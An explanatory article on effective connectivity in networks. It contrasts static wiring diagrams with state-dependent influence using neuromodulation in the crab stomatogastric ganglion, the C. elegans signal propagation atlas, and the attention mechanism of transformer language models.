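# Input-dependent effective connectivity: how neuromodulation, gating and attention change what a fixed network computes

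## Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Effective connectivity is the causal influence that one unit of a network has on another while the network is in a particular state or processing a particular input. The units may be neurons, brain regions, or components of an artificial neural network such as a language model. Neuroscientists distinguish effective connectivity from structural connectivity, meaning the physical or parametric connections that exist whether or not they are in use, and from functional connectivity, meaning statistical dependence between the activities of two units.

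The usual picture of a network is a static weight graph, in which each unit is a node and each connection is an edge with one fixed number, such as a count of synapses in a brain or a trained weight in an artificial network. Biologists have long had the full wiring diagram of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302 neurons and more than 7,000 connections, "and yet we are hardly in a position to predict its behavior", as the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini put it. Weinberger and Colombo (2018), in *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling*, quote that remark and add that even a complete diagram doesn't show which connections matter for which behaviour. One reason is that the same connection can be strong in one chemical state of a brain and weak in another. Similarly, a language model's weights stay fixed after training, but the influence of one word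 on another changes with the text. Can a separate graph for each state or input capture what the static one leaves out?

### What an edge means

An edge in a structural graph represents a physical connection. *Brain connectivity* (Sporns, 2007) describes the brain's structural graph as sparse and directed, fairly stable over seconds to minutes, but able to change over hours and days. At the time, only invasive tracing studies could demonstrate a direct connection between two neurons. Diffusion MRI maps the large fibre tracts of living people, but *Biophysical network models and the human connectome* (Woolrich and Stephan) points out that it shows neither the direction of a connection nor whether the brain is using it. In an artificial network, the structural connections can be read directly from the stored weights.

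Functional connectivity can be measured from recordings of activity alone. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, define it as statistical dependence between two neuronal systems, in the simplest case a correlation. It does not specify what caused the dependence. The resulting matrix is symmetric and mostly full, and its entries can shift within tens or hundreds of milliseconds. The same measure works on artificial networks. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) correlates the activations of each pair of artificial neurons across all training examples.

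Effective connectivity, for Friston and colleagues, is the influence one neural system exerts over another. It always has a direction, and to establish it a researcher needs either an intervention or an explicit model of what causes what. *Spectral dynamic causal modeling* gives the idea a precise form with two brain regions whose activities are x₁ and x₂:

dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂

The coefficient a₁₂ is the effective connection from region 2 to region 1. It gives the rate at which x₁ changes in response to x₂ while everything else stays fixed. In calculus this is a partial derivative, and the table of all such derivatives for a system is its Jacobian. (Dynamic causal modelling is a family of methods that fits equations like this one to brain recordings.)

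Unlike in a linear system, the derivative in a nonlinear system depends on the state at which it is taken. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) computes the Jacobian of every neuron's next state with respect to every neuron's present state in a simulated zebrafish circuit. A neuron near its maximum output barely responds to further input, so its derivatives there are close to zero. The study therefore averages the Jacobian over 11 probe states. This is a sensible way to get one matrix for comparing models, but the result is a static graph that no longer shows how the derivatives vary with state.

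### Origins in recordings of pairs of neurons

Friston and colleagues trace the idea of effective connectivity to work by Gerstein and Perkel in the late 1960s. At the time, neurophysiologists compared two neurons using a cross-correlogram, a histogram of how often one neuron fires at each delay before or after the other. The histogram averages over the whole recording, so a connection whose strength varied would look constant.

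Aertsen, Gerstein and colleagues (1989), in *Dynamics of Neuronal Firing Correlation*, wanted the time course. They took recordings in which the same stimulus came many times, and for each pair of moments u and v after its onset they counted how often neuron a fired at u and neuron b fired at v in the same trial. Two neurons that both respond to a stimulus will often fire together even with no link between them. The analysis therefore subtracts the coincidences that the two separate firing rates predict, and scales the remainder by the neurons' standard deviations σ:

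(⟨n_ab(u,v)⟩ − ⟨n_a(u)⟩⟨n_b(v)⟩) / (σ_a(u) σ_b(v))

Here n is the number of spikes or joint spikes in a time bin, and angle brackets denote an average over trials. For cases where one neuron drives the other, they also worked out a time-varying measure of connection strength called efficacy. It equals the probability that b fires given that a fired, minus the probability that b fires given that a did not.

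Aertsen and colleagues first tested the method on simulated neurons whose connection strengths they knew. In one simulation, the connection strength averaged 0.1 and followed a triangular time course during each stimulus. The analysis recovered this time course even when the stimulus also raised and lowered both neurons' firing rates. They then applied the method to recordings from lightly anaesthetised animals. A pair of neurons in a rat's cochlear nucleus, an early station of the hearing pathway, showed a narrow peak at a short delay, which suggests a direct excitatory connection. Modulations in the cochlear nucleus took as little as tens of milliseconds. A pair in a cat's visual cortex showed a peak centred on zero delay, which suggests shared input from unrecorded neurons. Other pairs had correlations that stayed level, and the data were not searched systematically, so the recordings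 show that fast modulation occurs but not how common it is.

In this work, "effective connectivity" meant the minimal model circuit that would reproduce the observed correlation. Aertsen and colleagues warned that this model does not uniquely identify the anatomy, because several circuits can produce the same correlation. They also noticed that a correlation that changes over time can always be described as either a small network with varying connections or a large network with constant ones. Activity reverberating through thousands of unrecorded neurons could make the link between two recorded neurons appear to strengthen and fade while every synapse stayed the same. Experimenters can rarely tell whether this is happening in a brain. They know that a language model is a large constant network because they have its weights, but it is still an open question whether the smaller, changing description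 explains more about any one output.

Friston (1994), in *Functional and effective connectivity in neuroimaging*, applied both terms to brain scanning, where the units are regions. Researchers have used them inconsistently since. Granger causality, for example, tests whether adding one signal's past improves a prediction of another signal made from that signal's own past. Sporns lists it among the ways of estimating effective connectivity. Friston and colleagues class it as *directed functional* connectivity, along with the related transfer entropy, because both detect a dependence between measured signals without modelling what produced it. *Topological Effective Connectivity Modeling in Brain Networks* (2026) still uses the wider sense, equating effective connectivity with directed statistical dependence. *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective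 connectivity* instead defines it as structural connectivity plus a model of how each node behaves. The causal sense carries over best to language models, where a researcher can change any unit and observe the result.

### Direct and total influence

Even in the causal sense, "the influence of j on i" can mean either the direct influence, along the edge from j to i, or the total influence, along every route from j to i.

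In *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) use algebra to distinguish structural from effective connectivity in large networks of neurons in a steady state without synchronised firing. The direct effective connection from neuron j to neuron i, V_ij, is the product of the synaptic weight, a filter that describes the synapse's time course, and the receiving neuron's gain. Gain is how much a neuron's output changes for a small change in its input. The weight is part of the network's structure, but the gain depends on the neuron's current operating conditions, so V_ij can change while the weight stays fixed.

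Longer routes come from multiplying V by itself. The entry (V²)_ij adds up V_ik × V_kj over every intermediate neuron k, which covers all the routes with one stop on the way; V³ covers those with two stops, and so on. The sum over routes of every length is

G = I + V + V² + V³ + … = (I − V)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Correlations mix all these routes together, including routes that start at some third neuron and reach both members of a pair. Wakhloo and Mizera found a way to pull them apart again: one-synapse connections leave fast peaks in a correlation, and longer routes leave slower ones. In a simulation of 1,000 neurons they used this to recover direct connections among a sample of 200 from 5.6 hours of activity. The result holds only for the steady state. The same network may leave that state under different inputs, and the equations then no longer apply.

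Regions can correlate through indirect routes, so a graph of correlations can look very different from the graph of influences that produced it. If region 1 drives region 2 and region 2 drives region 3, all three will correlate. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* illustrates how sparse effective connections can produce dense functional ones. Sokolov, Zeidman and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric high-order anatomical brain connectivity sculpts effective connectivity*, found that simulated indirect pathways through the white matter informed estimates of effective connectivity better than direct pathways did. An effective network inferred from activity does not reliably match the wiring even in its number of edges. In the simulated cultures of *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026), the density of networks inferred by transfer entropy approached the true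 density only as average axon length increased.

### One graph, three effects

Four units are enough to show how a fixed graph can have changing effects. X feeds A and B with a weight of 1 each. A feeds Y with a weight of 2, and B feeds Y with a weight of −2. Every unit passes on the sum of its inputs. X has no direct edge to Y, so it influences Y only through A and B.

When X rises by 1, A and B each rise by 1, and Y receives +2 from A and −2 from B, so Y does not change. If B is silenced by holding its activity at zero, the same increase in X raises Y by 2. If A is silenced instead, Y falls by 2. The effect of X on Y changes even though all four weights stay the same. If A and B respond to X with gains g_A and g_B, the total effect is 2g_A − 2g_B, which can take any value from −2 to 2 as the gains vary between 0 and 1. Someone with the complete static weight graph could list the effects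 that X might have on Y, but would need to know the state of A and B to say which one holds now.

One could object that the graph should include whatever silenced B as a fifth unit with its own fixed connections. Aertsen and colleagues described this choice between a small network whose connections vary and a larger one with fixed connections.

Simulated brain tissue behaves the same way without anyone silencing a unit. In *Dynamic Effective Connectivity of Inter-Areal Brain Circuits*, Battaglia, Witt and colleagues (2012) modelled small groups of interacting cortical areas and found that one structural arrangement could settle into several dynamical states, each with its own pattern of effective connections.

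The four units also show that two units can be correlated when neither influences the other. Suppose A and B each add independent noise, with the same variance as X, to the signal they receive from X. The correlation between A and B is then 0.5, although no edge joins them. If X reaches A a few milliseconds before it reaches B, A's past will also help to predict B, and a Granger test that leaves out X will wrongly indicate that A influences B.

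To find out whether one neuron affects another, we have to intervene. *When Two Become One* considers two real neurons, the second of which tends to depolarise just after the first fires. Either a connection or common input could explain this. Forcing the first neuron to fire tells the two explanations apart, because common input plays no part in a spike that the experimenter caused.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this difference a notation. P(B | A = a) is the probability of B on occasions when A happens to equal a, and P(B | do(A = a)) is the probability of B when someone sets A to a. Setting A cuts it off from its causes, so A no longer carries any information about X. In the example, a high B is more likely when A is observed to be high, but setting A high does not affect B. Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues (2011), in *Effective connectivity*, match conditional probability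 to functional connectivity and interventional probability to effective connectivity.

Observation can also give the wrong size for an influence. Setting A one unit higher raises Y by 2, but a researcher who only records A and Y and fits a line will find a slope of 1, because a high A tends to come with a high X and therefore a high B, which lowers Y. X shows no correlation with Y, even though it influences Y through both A and B. Methods that infer causes from correlations usually rely on the assumption, called faithfulness, that a missing correlation reflects a missing cause and not an exact cancellation. Valdes-Sosa and colleagues discuss this assumption, and the four-unit network violates it whenever A and B are both active.

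Researchers have few ways to intervene on a human brain. Valdes-Sosa and colleagues note that experimenters mostly control stimuli, which gives them control over the primary sensory areas and little else. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic pulse to excite a patch of cortex from outside the skull, reaches other areas near the surface, but the disturbance is unnatural and the rest of the brain compensates for it. Sporns nevertheless cites an informative experiment that combined these pulses with electrical recordings from the scalp and found that effective connections extend much less far across the cortex in non-REM sleep than in waking. In a language model, by contrast, a researcher can set any internal value to any number and run the model again.

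### Neuromodulators and the parts of a transformer

In brains, much of the change in effective connectivity comes from neuromodulators. These are chemical signals, such as dopamine and the small proteins called neuropeptides, that can make neurons more or less excitable or make synapses release more or less transmitter. A fast transmitter passes a brief signal from one cell to the next, whereas a neuromodulator can affect many cells at once. A map of synapses does not show which neuromodulators are present at a given moment. Activity in two areas that receive the same neuromodulator may also be correlated even though neither area influences the other.

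The artificial networks that matter most here are transformers, the design behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that later work has largely kept. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector begins the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into scores for the possible next tokens.

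Layers communicate only by adding to the residual stream, so multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one gives the "virtual weights" that link the two. These weights are fixed, and together they come close to a static weight graph for a transformer. The model can also be expanded into a sum over end-to-end paths, much as powers of V separate the routes through a network of neurons. Elhage and colleagues did this for small attention-only models with at most two layers, and reported much less success with feed-forward layers.

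A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers who study what such layers compute often speak of features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent recognisable properties of the input, such as the text being in French.

An attention head moves information from one position to another, and each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Two fixed matrices govern a head. The QK matrix decides where the head attends: it combines the vector at the current position with the vector at each available position, its own included, to give a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights are the attention pattern, A. The OV matrix decides what the head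 copies. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, the head adds

Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

to the stream at position i. Training fixes W_QK and W_OV once and for all. The model computes A anew for every text, and when A_ij is close to zero, almost nothing passes from position j to position i through that head, whatever W_OV contains.

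## How neuromodulators reconfigure small circuits whose wiring is known

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 26 to 30 neurons that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. An experimenter can take it out of the animal with its nerves attached, pin it in a dish of cold saline, and record from it for hours while it keeps producing the rhythms that would move the stomach muscles. Researchers can recognise the same neurons from one animal to the next and have mapped their connections. The chemical synapses between these neurons are all inhibitory. Many of the neurons are also linked by electrical synapses, which let current pass directly from one cell to another. Few circuits have a more complete static weight graph, so the ganglion is a good place to find out how much of a circuit's behaviour such a graph does not determine.

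### Two rhythms from one ganglion

The ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm filters chewed food and moves it on towards the gut. It runs continuously, with a cycle of about one second. One neuron, the anterior burster (AB), sets the pace. Electrical synapses connect it to two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons and two lateral posterior gastric (LPG) neurons, so all five fire bursts of spikes together. Each burst inhibits the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and a group of pyloric constrictor (PY) neurons. When the burst ends, LP recovers first and fires, then the PY neurons fire and cut LP's burst short, and the cycle begins again.

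The gastric mill rhythm moves the teeth inside the stomach. Fickling, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, report that each cycle lasts about 10 to 20 seconds. The rhythm runs only when sensory or modulatory neurons start it. In several versions, its core is a pair of neurons, the lateral gastric (LG) neuron and interneuron 1, which inhibit each other and so take turns firing. Other neurons also take part, including the inferior cardiac (IC) and dorsal gastric (DG) neurons. The two networks overlap a good deal. In the crab *Cancer borealis*, 22 of 26 neurons take part in one rhythm or both.

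Neuromodulators reach these cells from projection neurons in nearby ganglia and from the blood, since the ganglion sits inside an artery. More than 30 of them act on the pyloric network, according to *Tonic 5nM DA Stabilizes Neuronal Output by Enabling Bidirectional Activity-Dependent Regulation*. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024) cut the nerves that carry the projection neurons' axons in 19 crab preparations. This removed the projection neurons' input but left every synapse within the ganglion in place, and seven of the preparations no longer had a pyloric rhythm that could be analysed. Harris-Warrick showed that dopamine, octopamine and serotonin, each added alone, make the pyloric network produce different motor patterns.

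### What dopamine changes

A neuromodulator typically binds to receptors that trigger chemical reactions inside the cell. These reactions alter many proteins at once, including ion channels and proteins that set the strength of synapses, at the sending or receiving end. Roughly, channels that let potassium out quiet a neuron, and channels that let sodium or calcium in excite it. By shifting the balance between them, a modulator can make the same cell fall silent, fire steadily or fire in bursts.

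Dopamine's effects on the pyloric network are the best-documented example. Harris-Warrick and Johnson (2010), in *Checks and Balances in Neuromodulation*, reviewed years of measurements in the spiny lobster, whose pyloric network has 14 neurons. Two currents come up repeatedly. I_A is a brief outward potassium current that delays firing. I_h is an inward current that switches on when inhibition makes a cell's voltage more negative, and pushes the cell back towards firing. The table gives the main effects; VD is the ventricular dilator, another neuron in the network.

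| Where dopamine acts | What changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AB neuron | More calcium from stores inside the cell; less than half the usual calcium current through the membrane | Rhythmic bursting, probably with a limit on how far calcium rises |
| VD neuron | Less calcium current and, in many cells, more I_A; but also more I_h | Usually silence; after a brief puff of dopamine, a short dip in firing and then a longer rise |
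| LP neuron | Less I_A, more I_h | Faster recovery from inhibition, so earlier firing |
| PY neurons | Less I_A in most cells; more of a potassium current that spikes activate | Earlier and faster firing, with a ceiling on the rate |
| LP-to-PD synapse | More calcium entering LP's terminals; weaker response in PD | Stronger inhibition overall |
| PY-to-LP synapse | Transmission at a synapse that is often silent without modulators | An earlier end to LP's burst |

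In *Dopamine*, Sharples, Koblinger and colleagues (2014) add another site, the axon's spike initiation zone. A change there can alter which spikes a neuron sends out even if its synapses stay the same.

Dopamine has opposing effects on the LP-to-PD synapse. LP releases its transmitter, glutamate, in two ways, smoothly as its voltage rises and in pulses when it spikes. Dopamine strengthens the smooth release, both at the start of a train of repeated bursts and after the response has settled to a steady level. But it weakens transmission by spikes and greatly reduces PD's response to glutamate. Dopamine strengthens all of the PY neurons' output synapses, but its effect on calcium entry differs between release sites. Imaging showed that it increased calcium entry at about 40 per cent of the PY release sites, left another 40 per cent unchanged and reduced it at the remaining 20 per cent. The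 effect can vary within a single neuron, although the researchers first suspected differences between neurons. In six of the 17 experiments in which they imaged two sites on the same neuron, the calcium response rose at one site and fell at the other.

Harris-Warrick and Johnson suggest that these opposing effects keep modulation from going so far that the circuit stops working. This is plausible, but the measurements show only that the effects oppose each other, not what would happen if they didn't.

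Even the net strength of a synapse can be a poor guide to its influence. LP provides the only chemical feedback to the pacemaker neurons, and dopamine strengthens the synapse that carries it, yet under dopamine LP loses its ability to slow the rhythm. Johnson and Harris-Warrick showed this by silencing LP before and during dopamine and comparing the cycle frequencies. Inhibition can delay or advance the pacemakers' next burst depending on when in the cycle it arrives, and at one point it does neither. The effect disappears because dopamine makes LP start and stop firing earlier, which moves its inhibition to that point, when the pacemakers' voltage is already at its most negative.

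Serotonin produces the opposite mismatch. It inhibits LP and weakens the LP-to-PD synapse, yet silencing LP speeds up the rhythm more under serotonin than without it, because serotonin also weakens the PY neurons' inhibition of LP. LP then fires for longer, so its inhibition of the pacemakers, though weaker, lasts until later in the cycle, when they are more sensitive to it. Someone who measured only the LP-to-PD synapse would therefore predict the wrong direction of change in both cases. To predict it correctly, they would also need to know the PY-to-LP synapse and the currents that set when each cell fires.

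### A neuron that joins a second rhythm

The effects of dopamine described so far change how the pyloric network runs, but a modulator can also change which network a neuron belongs to. Fahoum and Blitz studied this in the LPG neurons of *Cancer borealis*, which normally fire only with the pyloric rhythm (*Neuronal Switching between Single- and Dual-Network Activity via Modulation of Intrinsic Membrane Properties*, 2021).

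Each of the crab's two commissural ganglia contains a projection neuron called MCN5. When Fahoum and Blitz stimulated MCN5 at 30 pulses a second, LPG began to alternate between its usual fast bursts and much longer ones in time with the gastric mill rhythm. They converted the intervals between LPG's spikes into frequencies and calculated what share fell in the gastric mill range, 0.05 to 0.19 hertz, rather than the higher pyloric range. The share was 0.3 per cent in plain saline and averaged 31 per cent across 11 preparations during MCN5 stimulation.

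MCN5 releases the neuropeptide Gly1-SIFamide, but adding the peptide to the saline had much less effect than stimulating MCN5. The wiring diagram helped to explain why. LP inhibits LPG, and the peptide on its own excites LP, whereas stimulating MCN5 inhibits it. Fahoum and Blitz suspected that MCN5 also releases glutamate onto LP, and tested this with picrotoxin, a drug that blocks glutamate's inhibitory effect in this system. Stimulating MCN5 cut LP's firing rate within its bursts from 15.5 to 7.3 spikes a second without the drug, but the rate stayed at about 11 with it.

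They then applied the peptide while silencing LP with a hyperpolarising current (one that makes a cell's voltage more negative). In 15 preparations, the gastric mill share of LPG's activity was 10.1 per cent with LP active and 28.4 per cent with LP silenced, close to the 31 per cent that MCN5 itself produced. The injected current could have leaked into other neurons through electrical synapses, so in 39 preparations they filled LP with a dye and killed it with light, which leaves its electrically coupled neighbours intact. The result was similar.

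In earlier examples of neurons switching networks, modulators had strengthened synapses from the second network, which then drove the switching neuron. Fahoum and Blitz looked for such a drive in LPG and found none. LPG kept producing slow bursts when LG, IC and DG were all silenced, although the gastric mill share fell from 31.3 to 15.8 per cent. Some of that fall may have occurred because the preparation deteriorated, since the share recovered only to 25.1 per cent afterwards. Silencing the two PD neurons, and with them the rest of the pacemaker group, abolished LPG's fast bursts in all nine preparations but not its slow ones. The slow bursts also persisted when picrotoxin and PD silencing together removed LPG's rhythmic input from both networks.

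The remaining possibility was that LPG generates the slow rhythm itself. If so, the rhythm's timing should depend on LPG's voltage, and it did. In one isolated preparation, bursts came every 28 seconds. Injecting positive current shortened the cycle to 22 seconds, negative current lengthened it to 43, and stronger negative current stopped the bursts. In two preparations, Fahoum and Blitz also killed one of the two LPG neurons, and the other still oscillated.

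LPG therefore stays in the pyloric rhythm through electrical synapses and joins the gastric mill rhythm through a change in its own membrane. In Wakhloo and Mizera's formula, a modulator could change an effective connection by changing the receiving neuron's gain. The peptide's effect on LPG goes further, giving the cell an oscillation it did not have before. The wiring still matters, since LP's inhibition can largely suppress the slow bursts while the peptide is present.

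Once LPG has two roles, it also changes how the two networks affect each other. Gnanabharathi and colleagues found that the pyloric rhythm speeds up during LPG's slow bursts and slows down during the long bursts of IC. Killing the LPG neurons removed both effects, even though IC kept firing at the same rate. IC probably slows the pacemakers indirectly, by inhibiting LPG, which passes the inhibition on through its electrical synapses. If so, the same connection speeds up the pyloric rhythm in one part of the gastric mill cycle and slows it down in another.

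If MCN5 were added to a fixed wiring diagram as another unit, its connection to LP would be an ordinary inhibitory edge, but no single number on an edge would describe how its peptide makes LPG oscillate. Hormones in the blood are even harder to include in such a diagram. Fickling and colleagues applied a low dose of Gly1-SIFamide to the ganglion in saline, in blood from unfed crabs, and in blood from crabs that had eaten an hour earlier. The gastric mill rhythm appeared only sometimes in saline, more often in blood from unfed crabs, and most often in blood from fed ones. Mass spectrometry found no peptides of the SIFamide family in either kind of blood, so some other hormone probably strengthened the effect. A meal can thus change the circuit's output without any signal passing through a synapse in the ganglion.

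### When a wiring diagram is enough

Changing a neuron's membrane does not always change the circuit around it. A five-neuron computer model in *Multiple Mechanisms Switch an Electrically Coupled, Synaptically Inhibited Neuron between Competing Rhythmic Oscillators* (Gutierrez, O'Leary and Marder, 2013) helps show when it does. The model is loosely based on the core of the stomatogastric ganglion. Two fast neurons inhibit each other, as do two slow ones. A hub neuron with its own intermediate rhythm connects the two pairs. It has an electrical synapse with one member of each pair and receives inhibition from the other member.

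The strengths of the synapses determine which rhythm the hub follows. With weak electrical synapses and strong inhibition (conductances of 2 and 6 nanosiemens), the hub oscillates with the slow pair. Swapping the two values makes all five neurons oscillate at one frequency. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, so it cannot predict the pattern on its own.

Gutierrez and Marder (2014), in *Modulation of a Single Neuron Has State-Dependent Actions on Circuit Dynamics*, then held the synapses fixed and varied only the hub's membrane. In the model, each type of ion channel contributes a current. For calcium it is

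I_Ca = ḡ_Ca × M∞ × (V − V_Ca)

where V is the cell's voltage, M∞ is the fraction of calcium channels open at that voltage, and V_Ca is the voltage at which no net calcium current would flow. The maximal conductance ḡ_Ca measures how easily calcium would flow if all the channels were open. Potassium and I_h have similar equations with their own maximal conductances, and a neuromodulator can be represented as a change in one or more of these.

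They simulated 3,600 neurons with different combinations of conductances and found 143 hub candidates that, in isolation, oscillated within 0.01 hertz of 0.57 hertz. The candidates' bursts differed in size and length. Neurons with similar frequencies can also respond differently to input. In one pair whose frequencies differed by less than 1.5 per cent, a positive pulse at almost any point in the cycle brought forward the next burst of the neuron with a low calcium conductance. In the neuron with a high calcium conductance, the pulse brought the next burst forward only modestly, and only when it arrived late in the cycle.

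Gutierrez and Marder put each of the 143 neurons into the hub position. With one set of synaptic strengths, the circuit behaved almost identically whichever neuron was the hub. With another set, its behaviour varied with the hub's conductances. Presumably the hub's inputs largely determine its activity in the first case, while its own properties also affect it in the second.

In the first case, a diagram that includes synaptic strengths is enough to predict the pattern, at least as a first approximation and for hubs with the same natural frequency. In the second, the prediction also requires the membrane properties of a single cell. A diagram that shows only which neurons connect is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Adding synapse counts would help only to the extent that they track synaptic strength, which modulators can change. Because the model assumes that synapses act instantly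 and that every neuron oscillates on its own, it can't be used to estimate how often real circuits fall into either case. It does show that the same wiring diagram can be enough to predict the pattern in one circuit state but not in another.

### Minimal structure or latent circuits

Two neuroscientists studying different animals reached similar conclusions about wiring diagrams. Eve Marder, who studies the stomatogastric ganglion, wrote in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) that the anatomical connectome, the full map of synaptic connections, provides "a minimal structure". On this view, the neuromodulators present at the time form the working circuit from that structure. Cornelia Bargmann, who studies the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, argued in *Beyond the connectome* (2012) that each wiring map encodes several circuits, some active and others latent at any given time.

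The worm offers a clear example of a latent circuit. A sensory neuron called ADL detects a pheromone. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its electrical synapses with a hub neuron called RMG promote gathering with other worms. Signalling through a neuropeptide receptor in RMG effectively silences the electrical route and leaves the chemical one working. Both routes are in the diagram, and the neuropeptide helps to determine which one counts. (The worm also has a good deal of signalling that bypasses synapses altogether.)

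Bargmann's description fits this case well, and it fits the lobster's PY-to-LP synapse, which is often silent until dopamine arrives. Marder's description fits LPG better. Searching every possible subset of active synapses in the crab's wiring diagram would not reveal LPG's slow oscillation, because finding it requires knowing which receptors and ion channels LPG has. The crab's behaviour therefore shows that a list of connections, even with their strengths, is an incomplete description. It does not show that anatomy in the widest sense leaves anything undetermined, since receptors and channels are physical properties too, and a richer map could in principle list them.

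### Limits on reconfiguration

More than 30 modulators can each alter many currents and synapses, which might let the pyloric circuit produce an almost unlimited variety of patterns. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) examined the patterns it produces under a wide range of conditions. They divided recordings from 426 crabs into 94,844 20-second segments and described each segment by the timing of LP and PD spikes. An algorithm then placed similar segments close together on a two-dimensional map.

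The segments formed clusters that the researchers could label by eye. The regular rhythm, in which LP and PD alternate, accounted for 57 per cent of the segments. In another state, PD bursts normally while LP skips cycles or fires only once, and in another LP is silent. Removing or adding modulators changed how often the circuit was in each state and how it moved between them. The researchers drew the cluster boundaries themselves, and the analysis covers only two neurons, a small part of the ganglion. But a second mapping algorithm arranged the data in much the same way, so the clusters are unlikely to be produced by the first algorithm alone.

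Modulators may even make circuits more alike across animals. Crabs differ considerably in the currents of their individual neurons, yet their pyloric rhythms are similar. Schneider, Cronin and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, asked whether having several modulators present at once contributes to this similarity. They chose three peptides, proctolin, CCAP and RPCH, which all activate the same inward current but have receptors on different, overlapping sets of neurons. An animal with few receptors for one peptide might have plenty for another, so a mixture could reduce the differences between animals.

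Researchers cut off the crab ganglion's natural supply of modulators and applied one, two or three peptides, keeping the total concentration the same. They then measured how much the rhythm's frequency, the timing of each neuron's burst and the number and rate of spikes varied from crab to crab. Mixtures reduced the variation at a total of 30 nanomolar, but not at 1 nanomolar, where the peptides barely act, or at 1 micromolar, where their effect is already at its maximum. The researchers always added the peptides in the same order without washing in between, so the preparations given three peptides had also spent longer in the dish. Time alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because the same sequence at 1 nanomolar did not reduce the variation.

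Averaging would account for part of this greater consistency. If crabs' responses to the three peptides varied independently and by the same amount, their responses to an equal mixture would vary about 58 per cent (1/√3) as much as their responses to a single peptide. But averaging should also make a single neuron with receptors for all the peptides respond more consistently from crab to crab. Schneider and colleagues isolated LP from its synaptic inputs and applied the same mixtures at 30 nanomolar, and its responses remained as variable as before. They suggest that the greater consistency arises from interactions between neurons.

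## What whole-brain measurements show about wiring diagrams

The stomatogastric ganglion could be a special case, because so many modulators act on so few neurons. Testing wiring diagrams on a larger nervous system requires activating many neurons one at a time, recording how the others respond, and comparing the responses with the anatomy. The roundworm *C. elegans* suits this well because it is small and transparent, and biologists have had a map of its synapses since 1986.

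### An atlas of influence in the worm

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, ran this test in the worm's head, which contains 188 neurons. They engineered worms in which every neuron made a light-sensitive protein that activates the cell, an indicator that glows more brightly when calcium rises, as it does when a neuron is active, and coloured markers that identify the cell. A laser activated one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while a microscope recorded calcium in the rest. The laser moved to another neuron every 30 seconds, in a mostly random order. The researchers held 113 awake worms still and recorded from each for up to 40 minutes.

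The recordings cover 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of those possible in the head. For each pair, the researchers averaged the response over the 30 seconds after the stimulus, then across trials and worms. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the response was strong and consistent enough to count as a connection. A separate test identified pairs that reliably showed no response. The 6 per cent is a lower bound because many pairs passed neither test, and some were observed only once, compared with up to 59 times for others.

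By the definitions used here, these are effective connections, because the experimenter caused the activity that spread, although Randi and colleagues call them functional. Each one is also a total rather than a direct influence, like an entry in Wakhloo and Mizera's matrix G.

The atlas broadly matches the wiring diagram. Neurons joined directly by a synapse were the most likely to influence each other, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route between neurons grew longer. Functionally connected pairs, in which one neuron influenced the other, were on average 2.1 steps apart in the wiring diagram. Left and right members of the same cell type, which often share electrical synapses, were eight times as likely to be functionally connected as pairs chosen at random. About 11 per cent of the functional connections were inhibitory, but this is probably an underestimate, because inhibition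 can be detected only in a neuron that is already active.

### How well anatomy predicts the atlas

The wiring diagram and the measured responses disagree about individual pairs of neurons. A large fraction of the pairs joined by a synapse reliably showed no response to each other. The synapse may not be silent in these pairs, since a second route could cancel its effect, as happened between X and Y in the four-unit network. A fair comparison therefore has to include all the routes between two neurons.

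Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from synapse counts, its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression, and the timing from common assumptions about worm neurons. They then activated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted voltage changes with the measured calcium responses, using one scaling factor to convert between the two. Their measure of agreement was

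R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − mean)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The anatomical model scored below 0, so its errors were larger than those from guessing the average. Its predictions still contained some information, because pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But some neurons responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response.

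Errors in the inferred strengths and signs may have contributed to the mismatch. The neuron AFD, for example, can inhibit its partner AIY through glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide. Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to the measured responses, but allowed no connections that were missing from the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but was still poor. The fit relied on simplifying assumptions, so the remaining error can't all be attributed to missing connections.

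Next they recorded from 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. Neurons store neuropeptides and monoamines (a family that includes dopamine and serotonin) in packets called dense-core vesicles, which do not release their contents properly without the UNC-31 protein. The mutants had a smaller proportion of connected pairs than normal worms, and their responses agreed better with the anatomy, though still not well. Signalling through dense-core vesicles therefore accounts for part of the gap. But the mutation disrupts both chemical messages that directly activate another neuron, which a fuller diagram could show as extra edges, and slower signals that change how neurons respond to their existing inputs. We can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

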